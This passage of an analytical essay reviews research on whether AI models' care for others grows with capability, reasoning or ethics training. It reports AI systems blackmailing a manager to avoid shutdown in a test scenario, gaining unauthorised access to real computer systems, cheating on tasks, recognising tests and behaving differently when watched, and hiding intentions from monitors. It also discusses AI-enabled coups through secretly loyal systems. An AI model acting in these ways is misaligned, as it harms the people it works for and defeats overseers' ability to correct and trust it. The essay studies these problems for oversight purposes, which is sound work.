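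Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report an experiment at OpenAI that is nearly the reverse of Betley's. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They wrote realistic conversations about health, law, business and other subjects, and rewarded the model for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. These conversations made up only 5% of the training data.

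The resulting model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not built for this purpose, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically reliable on 30 tests, and the model was reliably worse on three. In another version, all the special conversations were about health, but the model still became less deceptive and less likely to cheat on programming tasks. Training on good behaviour also made the model somewhat more resistant to later attempts to make it behave badly.

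In an outside replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) obtained the main effects with one freely available model but much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training conversations were not good enough to teach the newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve.

### Do newer models behave better?

OpenAI's newer models score higher on the traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues measured, with average scores rising from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. Greater intelligence may not explain the rise, because OpenAI also changed how it trained the models between releases, and part of that training aims at this kind of behaviour. The scores may also partly measure ability. For example, a model that knows more medicine will make fewer false claims about it, even if it cares no more about patients. Across models, the scores correlated most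 strongly with scores on a test of factual accuracy (ρ = .85).

It isn't clear that models have a single underlying "goodness" that could rise. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many tests of safety and honesty, and found that a model's rank on one test only weakly predicted its rank on another (average ρ = .11). The correlation was higher than chance, so the tests have something in common, but a model that rarely flatters users may still cheat on programming tasks.

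A more capable model can behave worse than a less capable one from the same generation. Claude Opus 4 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mentions that it was also more prone to harmful actions such as blackmail when a test gave it the opportunity. Later Claude models behaved much better on these tests, after Anthropic had changed its training. This is only one pair of models, but in this case training made more difference than capability did.

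Very capable models still do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and in the first three cases a configuration error had given the models internet access. Human mistakes were partly to blame, but Anthropic also blames the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harmful things in pursuit of a narrow task.

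Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks well of most current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he imagines choosing between what Claude 3 Opus and an average human would want if each knew more and had reflected further. He calls it a close call and would probably choose Claude. This is a personal judgment about an older model, and Hubinger remains very worried about future ones. But if he is right, a model can start with values that reflection would improve or at least not spoil, as it might those of an ordinary decent person.

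More capable models seem to have more consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models' choices between many pairs of outcomes were consistent. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The more capable the model, the better its choices could be described as pursuing a single set of goals. The researchers took this as evidence that models have values of a sort and do more than parrot opinions.

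However, a perfectly consistent agent can still be cruel, like Gibbard's Caligula. A consistent model with bad values would do harm more reliably than one with inconsistent preferences, which might do harm in one conversation and help in the next. So the finding fits the orthogonality thesis at least as well as the hope that intelligence brings better values.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. If reflection improves values, this reasoning should also make them treat others better. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this with games that economists use to study cooperation.

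In their public goods game, each of four players can keep some points or put them into a shared pot. The pot doubles and the players split it equally. If one player puts in 100 points, the pot becomes 200 and each player gets 50. The contributor loses 50 points overall, and the other three gain 150 between them. In the simple model from the first section, where w is the weight on other people's welfare, contributing scores −50 + 150w, so a player should contribute if w is above one third.

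Li and Shirado also used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each gain by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. The researchers ran each game 100 times with each model.

| Models (without reasoning → with reasoning) | Contributed to the pot | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given away as dictator |
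|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

In every family, the model that reasoned was less generous, though the size of the difference varied widely. The Claude result is the most informative because it compares one model with its reasoning switched off and on. The other rows compare separate models, which also differ in training. Companies train reasoning models heavily on problems with a correct answer, so these models may treat the game as an exercise whose textbook solution is to contribute nothing. Models that don't reason aren't always kind either, since DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

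Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o itself reason before deciding. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% when it went through 15 steps, and asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. This comparison uses the same model throughout, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows a plan to protect its own interests will naturally become more selfish. A useful follow-up would have the model consider how the others would fare as one of the steps.

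The reasoning didn't even benefit the models that did it, at least when they played one another. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 models earned more than their GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of them, but the more o1 models a group contained, the less it earned overall. Singer's escalator of reason is supposed to carry people from self-interest to an impartial view, and o1 apparently did not reach one. But no real person gained or lost anything in these games, and all of these models are now old.

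### Knowing and doing

A model can also use reasoning to excuse bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues studied a test with a fictional scenario in which a model works as an email assistant and learns that a manager called Kyle is about to shut it down. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

One model that chose blackmail wrote in its reasoning that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail". It called this an ethical grey area, then argued that its goal of serving American interests was too important to give up. The model recognised the moral problem and carried on, which resembles the darker version of rationalisation in Schwitzgebel and Rust's four accounts of reflection. We can't be sure the written reasoning caused the decision, since a model may settle on an action first and justify it afterwards.

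The gap between what a model knows and what it does also depends on which character it thinks it is playing. In a related test involving the sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. We wouldn't expect a change of name to affect a person's honesty so much. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs often do in science fiction.

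### Does teaching reasons help?

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train this behaviour away, and some training material worked much better than others. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in three kinds of fictional scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

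| Extra training | Amount of text | Took the harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

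Training on thousands of examples of an AI refusing made only a modest difference, but training on examples where it also explained why made a large one. In the most efficient examples, the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have.

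The model trained on advice did best on a separate set of audits, which covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in these audits. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

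Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they were apparently doing more than memorising it. But some of them had been trained on more of this material than others, which could have improved their recall and their behaviour separately.

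It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. The researchers got the better examples of refusal by telling the model that wrote them to be transparent or deeply opposed to deception, so the examples showed a different character as well as more reasoning. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of harmful choices rose back to 19%.

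The researchers paired well-behaved answers with an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals, and training on these pairs reduced bad behaviour further. This is especially hard to explain as the result of better reasons, because the instruction contains no moral insight. The training may have taught the model to behave well even when something is pushing it to be ruthless.

The OpenAI experiment also suggests that explanations may not be essential. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good answers in difficult, realistic situations, and the improvement spread widely without separate ethics training. Their graders did favour answers that were open about uncertainty and risk, so reasons weren't entirely absent. Both projects trained models on varied cases that require judgment, and this may matter more than whether the model learns to explain itself.

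Lindsey (2026), who leads Anthropic's interpretability research (the study of what happens inside models), is less optimistic about such training in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to give models good values and conduct, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

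These two accounts from the same company are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that only some methods carried over to new situations, and they tested mainly older and smaller Claude models. They say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not try. Lindsey's assessment came seven months later, when Anthropic had more capable models and more experience of how they behaved outside the laboratory, so it deserves more weight on the current situation. The earlier experiments are still good evidence that teaching by example alone is a poor method.

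### Insight or new values?

The training described in "Teaching Claude why" is quite different from explaining something to a person, although the title suggests giving an agent insight. A person who reads an essay against blackmail can think it over and reject it. When developers train a model on the same essay, they adjust its parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce text of that kind, whether or not it finds the argument convincing. In the simple model, training like this can change w itself.

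The same methods can produce opposite results. Lulla and colleagues made models darker or lighter with the same questionnaire items by reversing the answers. The items contained no new facts about how people suffer, so learning such facts can hardly have made the models callous. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then fine-tuned both on identical examples, and the models ended up with different values. If the examples had let each model work out what is right, we might have expected the two to agree.

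Training may sometimes bring out values the model already has. A model trained on millions of human stories and arguments can probably represent both kind and cruel characters, and OpenAI's researchers reversed emergent misalignment easily, which suggests that the kind character was still available. If so, lessons about ethics might work partly by making the model more likely to act as that character. Reminding a person of their own principles may have a similar effect, though a person usually has only one character to return to.

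Researchers could better test insight by giving a callous model the same arguments and facts to read before it makes a choice, without training it on them, and seeing whether it acts differently. They would also have to check that it wasn't just obeying what looked like an instruction to be nice. In the closest experiments so far, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and Claude reason before acting, and both became less generous.

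## What follows for the people who oversee AI?

In many of the experiments in the last section, researchers knew which models they had trained to behave badly. The people who oversee AI systems at companies and in government usually don't know whether a system was trained to behave badly, so they have to judge its values from what it writes and does. They decide what the system will do, so their own values matter too.

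### What does passing a moral test show?

A system that scores well on a test of moral questions probably knows which answers people consider right, but psychopathic prisoners often know this too. A fluent explanation of why cruelty is wrong is evidence of moral knowledge and skill with words, and a language model can have both without giving people's interests any weight when it acts. Good conduct under observation is better evidence that a system gives those interests weight, but a callous agent has reasons to behave well while someone is watching, and psychopathic patients at Oak Ridge won positions of trust.

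Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a test result should change an overseer's mind:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a well-disposed system passes ÷ chance that a callous system passes)

Suppose an overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that a new system is well-disposed and a 20% chance that it is callous, or odds of 4 to 1. Well-disposed systems pass a test 95% of the time, and callous ones pass it 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability that the system is well-disposed from 80% to only about 81%.

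| Test | Well-disposed systems that pass | Callous systems that pass | Chance of being well-disposed after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to pass | 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| Hard for callous systems | 95% | 10% | 97% | 18% |

A fail on the first test is more informative than a pass, because callous systems fail it twice as often as well-disposed ones. The second test is much better because callous systems usually fail it, although well-disposed systems do no better on it than on the first.

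Repeating the first test would help less than it seems. If ten such tests were independent, passing all of them would raise the 80% to 87%. But a callous system that passes one test because it knows what the examiners want to hear will probably pass the other nine for the same reason.

To detect callous systems, a test has to measure what a system does when caring about someone is inconvenient and nobody has mentioned ethics. For example, the overseer could ask for a plan to collect overdue debts and include a note in one customer's file saying that she is having chemotherapy. The overseer would then check whether the plan takes her illness into account without a reminder. Asking the system directly whether it would be wrong to harass her would not reveal callousness, because nearly any model can explain why it would be.

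### Models that recognise tests

Such a test works only if a callous system doesn't realise it is being tested. Suppose callous systems always behave well when they recognise the second test, and pass it 10% of the time when they don't. If they recognise it half the time, they will pass 55% of the time, and a pass will raise the overseer's confidence from 80% to only 87%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, they will pass 91% of the time, and the second test will be no better than the first.

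Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 746 conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors, and newer models have come out since.

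These figures show what models can do when asked, but not how often they consider this unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's usual traffic, and the researchers had to assume the models answered honestly.

There is less evidence on whether recognising a test changes what models do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar real work. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Behaviour improved when this information was correct and got worse when it was wrong. A model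 told that a test measures persistence, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would obey in real work.

Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempted it to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. This is a tentative result from one task. It fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured.

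Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's review of its models' internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. Overseers need that estimate to judge how far to trust a good audit result.

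### The limits of stated reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, an overseer can read it and look for bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose it by changing how they build models.

A model's internal activity may also contain information that its responses don't mention. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six freely available models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 94% of each model's responses contained no sign of recognizing the test. The strength of the internal pattern also barely predicted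 which responses would mention a test.

This doesn't prove that the models were hiding anything. The internal pattern may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and casual chat, and a model can represent a difference without it affecting the answer. But when the researchers strengthened the pattern in some of the models, those models more often mentioned being tested. The pattern is therefore related to recognising tests, and someone reading only what the models wrote would usually have missed it.

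The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, expects this problem to grow. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked, but relied on features of current models that might not last. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these features were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

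### What AI developers can do that clinicians can't

A psychologist who suspects that a prisoner is faking remorse has one prisoner, a few hours of interviews and some old files. AI developers have far more to work with, because they can make a thousand copies of a model, put each in the same situation with one detail changed, and erase the model's memory between trials. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment depended on this, since a prisoner given the same temptation twice would remember the first time.

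Developers can also make tests look like real use by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model answer instead. OpenAI also took roughly 100,000 conversations from a public collection, had five models write new final replies, and used another model to check the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

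A developer who can review 100,000 replies can find rare problems. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 replies, that sample will contain about ten examples, while a clinician who saw 50 replies would almost certainly see none. But old conversations show only how a model behaves in situations that have already come up. They may include thousands of requests for medical advice but no opportunity to help with a military coup.

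Looking inside a model could eventually solve this problem, because a callous disposition might be visible before the model can act on it. Researchers can already find patterns linked to recognising tests or playing a nasty character, but they are far from being able to measure how much weight a model gives to other people. UK AISI also found that experts disagree about how much staged temptations can show. Overseers of AI are still in a better position than prison psychologists if they use these methods instead of relying on asking the model about its values.

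### Callous people with powerful AI

An overseer who can judge AI systems accurately may still be callous. AI gives the people who control it better plans, more labour and more knowledge of others, without making them care more about anyone. Persson and Savulescu's worry about cognitive enhancement therefore also applies to AI.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) are most concerned about people with very high levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that such people often seek power and sometimes get it, and that advanced technology could let them do more harm than any past dictator, perhaps permanent harm. Someone like this who ran an AI project might also ignore warning signs, or pass on to the AI system a taste for making threats.

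They think the most dangerous people score high on Factor 1 of Hare's checklist and low on Factor 2. Such people are patient enough to stay out of prison, so most studies of psychopathy miss them.

The historical argument has weaknesses that Althaus and Baumann mostly acknowledge. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain more than personality does. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as war and corruption, "fairly weak".

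Studies of living leaders are inconclusive. In 2010, Babiak, Neumann and Hare assessed 203 managers and executives, and about 4% scored 30 or more on Hare's psychopathy checklist. The estimate for the general population is 1.2%, but the 4% was only eight people, and companies had picked the participants for management training. A 2019 meta-analysis by Landay, Harms and Credé found that psychopathic people were only slightly more likely than others to become leaders. Althaus and Baumann cite a study in which experts rated politicians with autocratic tendencies higher on dark traits than the average politician, but they note that the experts may have been biased.

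Some of the research also measures boldness rather than callousness. In a 2012 study by Lilienfeld and colleagues, experts rated American presidents, and the bolder ones tended to get better marks for their performance. We can learn little from this about whether callous people reach the top. Even if they are no more common among leaders than elsewhere, a large country will occasionally have one in a powerful job, and what happens then depends on how much he can do without other people's help.

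### Seizing power without many helpers

Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. Suppose a president's illegal order has to pass through 20 officers, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey only about 12% of the time, whereas obedient machines in their place would obey every time.

Real officers don't decide independently. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research suggesting that military units look for signs of who is in control and who will have support. A president who seems certain to win may get all 20 officers, and one who seems weak may get none. But a plotter with human subordinates at least has to worry that they won't support him.

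Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI far more capable than the systems of that time could let a few people, or even one, seize a country. It describes three ways in which AI would make this easier:

- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty to him, which they would pass on to the later systems they helped to build, including military ones.
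- A small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

The argument doesn't depend on AI systems having bad values, since a perfectly obedient system is the most useful kind to a callous ruler. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats the consolidation of power separately from outright coups and considers it probably more plausible, so coups may not be the main danger. An elected leader could install loyal AI systems in one ministry after another without using military force.

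### Screening leaders

Althaus and Baumann want tests for malevolence that people can't cheat, to use when choosing heads of government, chief executives and the people whose feedback trains powerful AI. Current tests are mostly interviews and questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass. Testers could also ask former colleagues, who may be harder to fool, but the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might eventually work better, but findings from brain research on psychopathy are inconsistent, so there is little reason to expect a usable test soon.

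Even a fairly accurate test for malevolence would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It will flag 16 malevolent candidates and 98 harmless ones, so about 86% of the people it flags will be harmless. It will also miss four malevolent candidates, who may well be the best liars of the 20.

A false result on a test for psychopathy could end someone's career, and the label would probably stick. Governments could also use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths. Some people think it is unfair to judge candidates who have done nothing wrong by a trait they can't change. Althaus and Baumann reply that we already accept intrusive checks for some jobs, since people who want a top-secret security clearance have to let investigators question their former spouses and neighbours.

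That comparison supports thorough background checks more than personality tests. A record of cheating partners or punishing critics is evidence about conduct. The candidate can dispute it, and it is relevant whether or not he is a psychopath. A positive test could reasonably prompt a closer look at that record, but with 98 false alarms for every 16 correct ones, it shouldn't decide anything alone.

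### Dividing authority

Dividing power has the advantage that nobody has to work out who is callous. If 2% of officials would abuse a powerful system and its use requires approval from three officials chosen at random, the chance that all three would abuse it is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. The calculation fails if one leader appoints all three.

Forethought suggests many measures of this kind. Separate teams would control different stages of building a model, several people would have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and the military would buy its AI from more than one company. Legislators from all the main parties would learn what the most capable systems can do. Some of these would slow work down, which gives companies and armies racing their rivals an excuse to drop them.

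Wider access is also dangerous, because more people could misuse powerful systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that safety depends heavily on whether anyone can hold the users to account. Forethought proposes matching access to how dangerous each tool is. It would share strategy tools widely, but give access to military tools only to several government bodies that monitor one another.

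### AI systems that refuse

Another proposal is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, as some soldiers would. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policies already prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power. The benchmark measures how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether the amount of help depends on the user's nationality or language. This matters because a model that refused only some would-be rulers would be favoring the others.

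An AI's refusal can protect people even if the AI doesn't care about them, but it is less reliable than refusal by a human army. Twenty copies of one model will probably all obey or all refuse, so they provide closer to one chance of refusal than twenty. Buying from several companies would help. People inside an AI company may also have access to versions without safeguards, or be able to remove the safeguards with further training, so Forethought recommends security measures that apply even to senior executives.

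A model that always defers to the rules also defers to whoever makes them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives the example of a volunteer who leaves water in the desert so that refugees don't die of thirst. A new law has made this a crime, and the model refuses to help the volunteer stop a truck's tracker from revealing its route. People will disagree about that case, but a usurper who had taken over the legislature would benefit from a model that never helped anyone break the law. A model that can tell just rules from unjust ones would be better, though overseers would then have to trust its moral judgment.

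### Could AI advice make overseers better?

AI might also improve its overseers. Most people in charge of AI presumably care about others to some degree, and a good AI adviser could point out who a decision would hurt, or that a minister was applying one standard to allies and another to critics. It would have more time and patience than a human ethicist. The classes on factory farming suggest that this kind of prompting can change what people do when they already have some concern and the sacrifice is small.

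AI advice influences moral judgments. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 767 Americans a trolley problem along with advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants' judgments tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have reached the same judgment without it. Since the advice moved people in both directions, the experiment shows only that it can change moral judgments, not that it improves them.

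Flattery could make AI advice harmful. In 2025 Cheng and colleagues reported experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants. Those who got advice from a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A leader who can choose his own adviser may well choose a flattering one.

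A better trial would give officials an AI adviser they had not chosen, and check months later whether their decisions had become fairer to people who could do nothing for them in return. Advice is least likely to help with a callous leader, who could ask the same system which critics are easiest to frighten. The system might still restrain him if the law required him to publish its assessment of who a decision would harm, because he would then have to justify the decision to people who care about that harm.
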